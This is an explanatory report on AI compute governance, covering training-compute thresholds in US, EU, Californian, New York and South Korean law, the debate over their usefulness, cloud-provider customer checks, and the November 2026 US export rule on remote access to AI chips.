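President Biden based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. A company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to, had to tell the government, describe how it protected the model's weights, and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not require companies to run such tests, but Heim and Koessler (2024) pointed out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a company with no results to report would have looked irresponsible.

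The second limit applied to hardware, whatever its owner used it for. Anyone with a cluster in one data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, over fast internal connections, had to report it. At full speed such a cluster would reach the order's other limit in under two weeks:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Running at a more realistic third of its full speed, a cluster just large enough to be reportable would need about 35 days to train a reportable model. Leading training runs usually last two to four months, so a cluster a third of that size could have trained such a model without being reportable itself. The cluster rule was therefore a partial check on developers who did not report a run.

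Reaching the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips using 16-bit numbers, or half as many using 8-bit numbers. The order did not specify which format to assume. xAI's Memphis site became the first with 100,000 H100s in July 2024, nine months after Biden signed the order. The site's successor, Colossus 2, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 19 hours at full speed.

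The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies that it thought were developing such models, according to *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), a post on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts. In September 2024, BIS proposed in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that companies report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The proposal would also have raised the connection speed that defined a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

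### Where the numbers came from

The White House never explained why it chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and nobody has published a calculation that links that number to a particular danger. Training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about a fifth as many operations, so the threshold excluded every known model, though the next generation might reach it.

The European negotiations are better documented. On 28 November 2023, four weeks after Biden's order, Spain, which then chaired the Council of the European Union, sent the other governments a draft, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It also set the compute threshold at 10²⁶. A second test would have covered any model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. By 6 December, a new draft had lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵ and dropped the automatic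 test for business users. The number of users became one of several criteria officials could use to designate a model, as Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported the next day.

Hacker (2023), a law professor, wanted an even lower threshold, arguing that 10²⁵ would cover only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others. A threshold of 10²⁴ would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which Hacker thought already posed systemic risks. So within two weeks there were three candidates, each ten times the next, and the clearest difference between them was which companies' products they would cover. Choosing a threshold this way is defensible when time is short, but the threshold goes out of date as soon as those products do.

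*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as saying that the American threshold had huge "signaling power". The Spanish draft is consistent with his view, as are the later laws in California, New York and South Korea, which all adopted 10²⁶.

### How the European presumption works

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies models with these capabilities as posing systemic risk. A developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence about its model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent, based on criteria that include the number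 of parameters, the training data and the number of users.

Developers do the first calculation themselves, as Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* noted soon after the political deal. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, estimated that a developer would know that its model will pass one to three weeks before the main training run begins. Companies plan before they commit tens of millions of dollars of computing time. Before training, however, there is no model to test, so the regulator learns little about risk from an early notice.

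The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a much lower figure, 10²³ operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. They also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Under the draft version, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a company that uses more than a third of 10²⁵ operations to modify a model already classed as a systemic risk takes on the duties of its developer. The Commission's AI Office knew of no modification that large.

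### California, New York and South Korea

SB 1047 would have gone furthest. Besides the duties in the table, it would have let California's attorney general sue a developer whose model caused, or imminently threatened, a catastrophe. Data centres would have had to verify the identity of customers renting enough compute to train a covered model, as Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* explained. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

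A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same number of operations. It differs mainly in requiring companies to publish how they address catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish, without prescribing audits or a shutdown capability. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Newsom's objection that compute thresholds can miss dangerous small models applies equally to SB 53, but missing one undermines a transparency law less than a law meant to prevent catastrophes.

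New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a spending test like SB 1047's. The Act also covered models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that aligned most of it with California's law, including that law's revenue test.

South Korea's parliament left the training-compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Under the decree, the rule applies only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and is capable of seriously affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. A developer whose system exceeds the threshold can therefore still argue that the rule doesn't apply to it.

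### The case for a first filter

Heim, who had co-led the 2024 joint report, wrote the fullest defence of thresholds with Leonie Koessler, a lawyer who was also at GovAI. They call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Each link is imperfect, and the imperfections compound. If every link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

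Defenders of compute thresholds argue that compute is better than the alternatives for identifying which models a regulator should look at before they are finished. Nobody can count a model's users before its release or test its capabilities before its training. A developer can estimate compute in advance, and a cloud provider can check the estimate without seeing the model. A developer who stays under the threshold by using less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. The threshold also spares small firms, since large amounts of compute are expensive.

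Crossing the threshold should therefore trigger only duties that do little harm if imposed by mistake, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results should then determine whether the developer has to do anything more. Heim and Koessler compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which an online platform with 45 million monthly users must assess its risks. They would allow a few precautions from the start, such as protecting the model's weights, as long as the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that the number of training operations should never determine whether a risk is acceptable.

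*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if a law only requires developers to register, the worst result of a badly placed threshold is unnecessary paperwork for some companies. This is true of models that the threshold catches by mistake, but it leaves out the models that the threshold misses, which the government may learn nothing about.

### Hooker's case against

Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the language-model company Cohere, published her essay in July 2024. She mainly objected that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast for any fixed threshold to work. Fixed limits work for blood alcohol or birth weight because the distribution hardly changes from year to year. In AI, the best score on a public leaderboard among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters,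 did worse than Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion.

Hooker's comparisons weaken the case for compute thresholds less than they seem to, because they use parameter counts, while the laws set thresholds in operations. By the usual formula, training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations, since Meta used some 15 trillion tokens. Falcon took about 4 × 10²⁴, so it was 22 times larger but used only five times as much compute. BLOOM, another of Hooker's examples of a large model outperformed by a smaller one, used less compute than Llama 3 8B. Falcon still supports her point, though, because it used more compute than the smaller model that outperformed it, and Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms make a threshold less effective over time.

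Hooker argued more convincingly that nobody can predict what a model trained with 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations will be able to do. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, predict loss well but specific abilities much less reliably, and researchers often fit them to fewer than a hundred models. A regulator worried about biological weapons therefore has no scientific basis for choosing one threshold over another.

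The order's separate threshold for biology, 10²³ operations, illustrates the problem. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, had exceeded it sixfold without appearing more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid this lower threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data, because the order covered only models trained "primarily" on them. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for biology, where data quality matters more and many more laboratories can afford the training.

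Hooker proposed ranking models each year on an index of several measures and examining the top 5 to 10%. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median, so the line rises with wages. Such an index would catch some models every year, including models already in use, whereas the American threshold caught none at the time. But someone has to test every model to rank it, which Heim and Koessler's filter is meant to avoid, and the ranking comes too late for precautions during training.

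### Models above each line

| Date | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | GPT-4 and perhaps two or three others (Hacker) | None known |
| July 2024 | One officially reported, several estimated (Heim and Koessler) | None reported |
| June 2025 | More than 30 (Epoch AI) | At least one, Grok 3 |
| Start of 2027, forecast | | About 30 (Epoch AI) |
| End of 2028, forecast | 165 (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*) | 81 (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*) |

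The last row gives median projections from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), in which the number of models added grows each year. Shorter-term forecasts have been even less certain. For the year from August 2025 to August 2026, Erben and colleagues' projections of the total above 10²⁵ ranged from 25 models to 2,007, which makes it hard for a regulator to plan how many evaluators to hire.

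The European threshold no longer singles out the largest models. Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as the threshold requires. Heim and Koessler read the Act as referring to whichever models are the most advanced at a given time, which would require the Commission to keep raising the number. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, who include Heim and Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla, recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, reviewed twice a year. They wanted it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

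Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which makes the study's advice to raise the Commission's threshold look risky. Under the higher threshold, the presumption would have missed some of the most advanced models in the world, and officials would have had to designate them one by one. The existing threshold covers too many models, but it is more likely to include these.

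California's SB 53 already exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations from its requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model, however capable they are. Anthropic would still have to publish and follow a safety framework, even if its new model fell below the threshold, as long as it has trained at least one model above it, which seems likely.

### Distilled models and reasoning models

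DeepSeek was an early test of both sides' arguments. Its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 the company turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best public one on many tests. The additional training was small by comparison, so one of the most capable models of its day fell below every general threshold in the table. Hooker had predicted such cases, and Heim and Koessler had expected the link between compute and risk to weaken only gradually.

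Distillation can take a model further below the line. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a developer that trains a large "teacher" model and then uses it to train a smaller "student" with nearly the same abilities. The EU counts the compute that goes into artificial training data, but this does not necessarily close the gap. Suppose that Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, writes a trillion tokens of training text, and a student with 30 billion parameters learns from these and four trillion others:

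- writing the text: 2 × 405 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations
- training the student: 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion = 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations

The total is 1.7 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, about a sixth of the European threshold, although training the teacher took almost four times the threshold. New York's original bill addressed this more directly by covering a distilled model based on the model it was distilled from. Fenwick points out that the Commission can also designate a student based on its capabilities.

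*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), examines how a developer might deliberately stay below a threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists the four techniques they identified. Three build on existing models, by fine-tuning a smaller one, reusing parts of others, or expanding one. The fourth is to use more compute for inference, which requires no extra training. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers.

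Ord notes that gains from extra inference tend to level off until researchers find a way past the plateau, so a model of GPT-4's ability could probably not make good use of 100,000 times the usual compute. But Ord still thinks that inference threatens the whole approach of training-compute thresholds, and that counting it would be hard. The same model can answer a simple question in a second and spend a day on a hard one, so whether it exceeded the limit would depend on the user. Ord suggests keeping the 10²⁶ threshold for training and adding a lower one for systems that make heavy use of inference. No government has adopted this. Ansari found in September 2026 that none of the American, European and British approaches covered inference after release.

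Lawmakers chose a better way to count training compute than their advisers did. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. The EU's lawmakers had already chosen to count all the compute that improves a model before release, and California's law explicitly includes reinforcement learning. The growth of reinforcement learning has since justified this broader count, which looked fussy in 2024.

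### How regulators have adjusted

The Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months, according to the same report. Ansari still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ in September.

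One alternative is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. According to the 2025 forecast, such a rule would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer could not be sure of its legal duties until it knew how much compute its competitors were using for training. Companies no longer publish those figures, so the regulator would have to announce the threshold, which would reveal roughly how large the leading run was.

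American states have instead added tests based on the company. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for moving in this direction a few months before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53. It reasoned that a powerful AI system may combine several models with other software, so rules based on the traits of one model regulate the wrong thing and quickly go out of date. California compromised by using compute to identify the models the law covers and revenue to identify the companies with the heaviest duties.

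A revenue test protects start-ups and universities, and a company cannot easily avoid it by changing its training methods. But revenue measures commercial success, so a well-funded laboratory with no products, as Safe Superintelligence was in 2025, could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and still have only the lighter duties. Under the cost test in SB 1047, a training run could have become exempt because computing got cheaper, although the model would be no less capable. If 10²⁶ operations now cost about $170 million and AI chips keep giving 49% more performance per dollar each year, the cost will fall below $100 million in about 16 months, and the bill would no longer have covered a run of that size.

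From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature would still have to enact any changes.

### What compliance has shown so far

The American order was in force too briefly to provide much evidence. Grok 3, the first model thought to exceed the order's threshold, came out four weeks after the order was revoked. xAI must have planned the model and done most of the training while the order was in force, so the company may have had to report the training run, but the government has not published any company's reports.

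Most of the leading Western developers signed the code of practice that the European Commission offers as a way to comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed all of it in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

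A company that signs a code may still have counted its operations incorrectly. Erben and colleagues recommended that developers report two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's design, so that officials could look for discrepancies. They also suggested investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, and protecting employees who expose false figures. The performance check has become harder to use, because an honest report from a company efficient enough to train a leading model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would look the same as an understated count.

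The first public dispute under California's law was about safeguards, not how much compute a model had used. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's published framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage and that the framework did not require the safeguards for that model.

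## Customer checks and licences for rented computing power

Under all of these laws, developers count their own operations. A developer that rents chips also leaves a record with its cloud provider, which has to know how many chips each customer used, and for how long, to bill them. Brundage and colleagues had singled out cloud providers in 2020 because each serves many developers. By 2023 there was a second reason to look at cloud providers, because Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips could rent them instead.

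### Why export controls did not cover renting

US export law applies when goods, software or technical knowledge reach someone abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap for rented computing power to advisory opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In January 2009 BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014. BIS did not count it as an export when a foreign customer used a program on a remote server and could not download it. After October 2022, this reading meant that a company in Shenzhen could lawfully rent a cluster of H100s, even though nobody could ship those chips to it without a licence.

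BIS narrowed the gap a little in November 2023 by extending the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. But the requirement depends on who receives the chips, so if a Malaysian firm bought them and rented them to a Chinese customer, the recipient was still Malaysian. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated the requirement in guidance dated 31 May and added that it did not oblige bona fide data-centre operators to stop what they were already doing.

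### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

Banks have long had to identify their customers, find out who owns the companies that open accounts, and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government place similar duties on companies that rent out computing power. Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim published it in October 2023, the same month as the revised chip controls and President Biden's executive order.

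Their scheme has four parts:

1. The government sets a threshold of compute high enough to leave ordinary customers alone, and adjusts it over time.
2. Providers check and keep records on customers above the threshold, and report high-risk ones.
3. The government builds up the staff and expertise to design the scheme with industry and enforce it.
4. Other countries adopt compatible rules, so that customers can't avoid the checks by renting elsewhere.

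Egan and Heim saw renting as an opportunity as well as a loophole. A government has little control over chips once it lets a company buy them, whereas a provider can limit how much computing power a customer rents and cut off access at any time. This is a strong argument against simply banning rentals to foreign companies, since a ban gives up both information about these customers and the option of cutting them off later. These advantages depend on someone watching the customer, however, and in 2023 no rule required anyone to do so.

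The fourth part is the most demanding. American companies dominated the cloud market outside China, so an American scheme was worth having on its own. But smaller firms in Asia and the Gulf were building data centres full of Nvidia chips, and a requirement on American providers would not have applied to those firms.

### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

Cloud providers promise customers not to look at their data, and a scheme that broke this promise would drive customers away. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, published in March 2024, Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and five co-authors examined how much a provider can learn about a customer's work without looking at the data. They concluded that providers mostly already have the information needed to determine how much compute the work has used and whether it is training, inference or something unrelated to AI.

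The amount follows from the bill. Suppose that a customer rents 4,000 H100s for 60 days. Even at top speed, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second:

4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 60 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

The true total will be lower than this upper bound, perhaps a third of it, but the provider can already be sure that the customer has not trained a model with 10²⁶ operations on these chips. An upper bound is often enough for a regulator because it rules out a training run of that size for nearly every customer.

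A provider can infer the type of work from the chips' data traffic and power use, without reading what they are computing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and they constantly exchange results with one another. Chips that answer users' questions exchange more data with the outside world, and their load rises and falls with the time of day. But a customer could disguise training by adding artificial traffic or varying the load.

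A customer can also split a project between two providers, much as money launderers split deposits to stay under a bank's reporting limit. Each provider would then see only half of the compute. The government could add the halves together only if both providers reported them, so the reporting limit has to be well below the size of run it is meant to reveal. Customer checks also don't apply to companies that use their own data centres. xAI trained Grok 4 in its own data centre, so a scheme limited to rentals would not have covered the largest training run on record.

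*Governing Through the Cloud* gives cloud providers four roles: securing models against theft, keeping records for policymakers, verifying customers' claims about their work, and enforcing rules by refusing or ending service. The United States was beginning to attempt the record-keeping role. Verification and enforcement raise a harder problem, because they would make private companies police customers who are sometimes also their competitors. Microsoft and Google, for example, rent computing power to AI companies whose models compete with their own.

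### The proposed rule of January 2024

Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who used their services to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department wrote its own definition of such models, the order required a report only if a training run exceeded its limits on both total operations and cluster speed. A foreign customer could therefore have avoided being reported by renting fewer chips for longer.

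The order built on one that President Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. Trump's order called for identity checks on foreign account holders because hackers were renting American servers under false names and moving on before investigators could find them. It had nothing to do with training AI.

The Commerce Department combined the two orders in one proposal, which it published on 29 January 2024. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to:

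- find out whether each customer was foreign and, if so, verify the customer's identity and record details such as address and means of payment
- identify the people who owned or controlled customers that were companies
- certify to the department each year that they had a working system of checks
- report within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a large model of the kind described, with the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected dates, and the customer's cybersecurity practices

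The identity checks applied to accounts of any size, including free trials. This drew the most persistent objection in the public comment period, which closed in April. Cloud companies and their trade associations argued that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so a rule about foreigners would end anonymous accounts for Americans too. They expected foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States with looser checks. They also feared conflicts with privacy law in Europe and elsewhere, and pointed out that a competent criminal could supply a stolen identity.

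These are serious objections to checking every small account, but they are much weaker against the reports on large models, because almost nobody spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing anonymously. The better objection to the AI reports was that providers would have to say what a customer was training, which many of them did not know and had promised not to find out. A report limited to chip-hours and identity would have avoided that problem. The department also attached the narrow AI rule to a broad rule about hackers, so everyone who opposed the broad rule became an opponent of the AI rule too.

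President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on large models, but Trump's 2021 order still supported the identity checks. No final rule followed. The Cloud Security Act would require less of providers than either order did, because its reports would be voluntary.

Customer checks did become part of chip licensing in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for selling certain chips to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions cover the buyer's know-your-customer procedures for keeping unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The checks are therefore tied to sales of particular chips, and are carried out by the companies that the export controls are meant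 to restrain.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress wanted to close the gap in the statute. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, to let the government control remote access to restricted items as it controls their export. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up before the session ended. Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, reintroduced the bill in 2025. Lawler told Congress that renting gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed this version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and it has been pending in the Senate since.

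The bill gives BIS a new power and lets the agency decide how to use it. The bill itself sets no threshold and imposes no duty on any provider. That may explain the lopsided vote, because cloud companies and China hawks could each hope the eventual rules would suit them.

### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The administration acted without waiting for the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over ties to a company suspected of diverting chips to China. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The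 rule uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI", following an executive order that made the same change.

The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. That group has more than 20 members, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Officials decide on applications case by case.

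The rule covers data centres anywhere and applies according to where the customer comes from. A data centre in Norway needs a licence for its chips if it rents enough of them to a company from Beijing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly described the rule as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

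12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

With 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s can perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, less than a hundredth of the cluster size in Biden's order. At a third of their top speed, they would need more than 60 years to repeat Grok 4's training. But DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which 760 chips of the same speed could supply in about five months. The threshold therefore keeps Chinese companies from training the largest models of the day on rented chips, but still lets them train a model like the one that alarmed Washington in January 2025.

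A company can't avoid the threshold by spreading its chips over several "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule adds up the capacity of sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It does not seem to combine separate sites with separate providers. Splitting a training run across those sites would be difficult without linking them, but a company that only wants to answer users' questions can run a copy of its model at each one.

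The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the owner or operator needs a licence. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply, so the rule still covers a server assembled in Taiwan around Nvidia chips.

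Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, and a company can't escape it by deliberately not asking. Under the rule, this means data centres, chip exporters and foreign factories must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. This is in effect a know-your-customer duty, but unlike in Egan and Heim's scheme, a company checks its customers to find out whether it needs a licence, and has nothing to report if it doesn't.

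The licence requirement for data centres does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shop or videos for a social network. BIS considers these less of a threat. The exclusion matters to companies like ByteDance, the Beijing-based owner of TikTok, which runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models. The same chips can do both, so a provider that relies on the exclusion has to know whether its customer is running a recommender system or training a language model. This is a finer distinction than the one between training and inference, which *Governing Through the Cloud* argued providers could draw from the outside.

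Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need. The exemption covers only this requirement, so the American company still needs a licence if it plans to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese customer.

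**Chip factories and packagers.** A company that can neither buy nor rent Nvidia chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them. Factories already had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show that it was not. The rule leaves them fewer ways to show this when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence to receive AI chips. That should make it harder to repeat Huawei's indirect purchases from TSMC.

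BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the previous administration's worldwide licensing scheme, including its control on exporting the weights of certain models.

### When each part applies

The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it in the Federal Register. It gives a 90-day grace period to data centres that were already serving the listed companies, but not to new chip sales. News reports differed on both points. ABC News wrote on 16 November that the rule had taken effect immediately, and Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences.

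| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS makes the text public |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect, including for new shipments and changes of use |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already providing significant compute to the listed companies must have a licence or stop |

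A data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". The government's leverage over such a site comes mostly from the site's need for more chips, because a sale that was legal when it took place is hard to undo. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". BIS twice told the industry that renting out computing power was not an export, and a company that relied on this advice would have a reasonable case in court. This is one reason the Remote Access Security Act would still matter, since it would give BIS explicit authority over remote access.

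Another reason is that the rule seems to leave out data centres inside the United States. It controls exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and an American company that installs chips in Virginia does none of these. A Chinese company could still rent those chips. Egan and Heim would have worried less about such a customer than about one renting chips in Malaysia, because American officials can inspect the Virginia site and order the provider to cut off access. But no rule currently requires the provider to tell officials about the customer.

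### Nationality in place of scale

Biden's order, the 2023 proposal and the new rule all treat data centres as checkpoints, but they look for different things:

| | Egan and Heim (2023) | Proposed rule (January 2024) | BIS rule (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers concerned | Anyone above a compute threshold | Foreign customers of any size | Companies from China and other listed countries |
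| Who has the duty | Compute providers | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chip exporters, and data centres abroad |
| Scale | Largest AI projects, adjusted over time | None for identity checks; about 10²⁶ operations for AI reports | About 760 H100s |
| What the government learns | Who the high-risk customers are | Which foreigners train large models | What applicants put in licence requests, plus sales to US companies in five countries |
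| Without government action | Access continues | Access continues | Access stops |

The researchers wanted to know about every large training run because they thought any developer might build something dangerous. Under the rule, the government would learn nothing about a reckless developer in California, or one in Abu Dhabi with no Chinese owner. Officials would also have less to do, since they don't need to judge whether a model is dangerous. This is an advantage for someone mainly worried about China's military. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race".

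A company's headquarters is also easier to change than the amount of compute it uses. Manus, a start-up known for its AI agent, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. A provider with such a customer has to work out, as banks do, whether the move is real and who now owns the company. Unless providers report to a central office, each has to check this alone, and a customer rejected by one can try another.

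Nvidia began restricting rentals before the government did. A week before the rule came out, Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that the company was requiring at least 51% of its overseas cloud partners' business to be non-Chinese. If that refers to capacity, a partner with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, whereas under the rule it needs a licence to rent them more than about 760.

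The first figures on the rule's effect come from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, which has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The rule is barely two weeks old, so many of these deals may just be waiting for a licence. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad. Training at home would require scarce Chinese chips, whatever Nvidia chips the government lets in, or smuggled ones. Running models abroad in small, separate rentals would be legal, and providers have the least reason to look into that kind of use.

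## The AI Diffusion Framework and the chip-sale rules that followed

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power also withdrew most of a far broader scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework came out on 13 January, a week before President Biden left office. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to nearly any country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was headquartered, how many chips it wanted and how well it could protect them.

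Earlier chip rules mainly determined who could not buy chips, while the Framework also determined how much computing power everyone else could have. This required most of what researchers had proposed since 2018: a way to measure computing power, security standards for data centres, a training-compute threshold, and customer checks by cloud providers. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to stop China from getting chips through third countries. They also wanted to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries while Gulf states were offering cheap power and plenty of money.

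### Three groups of countries

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence needed for companies based there, with some paperwork |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | Licences up to a national quota, and more for approved data-centre operators |
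| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

The quotas applied only to the middle group. Each country in it could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million over the three years from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

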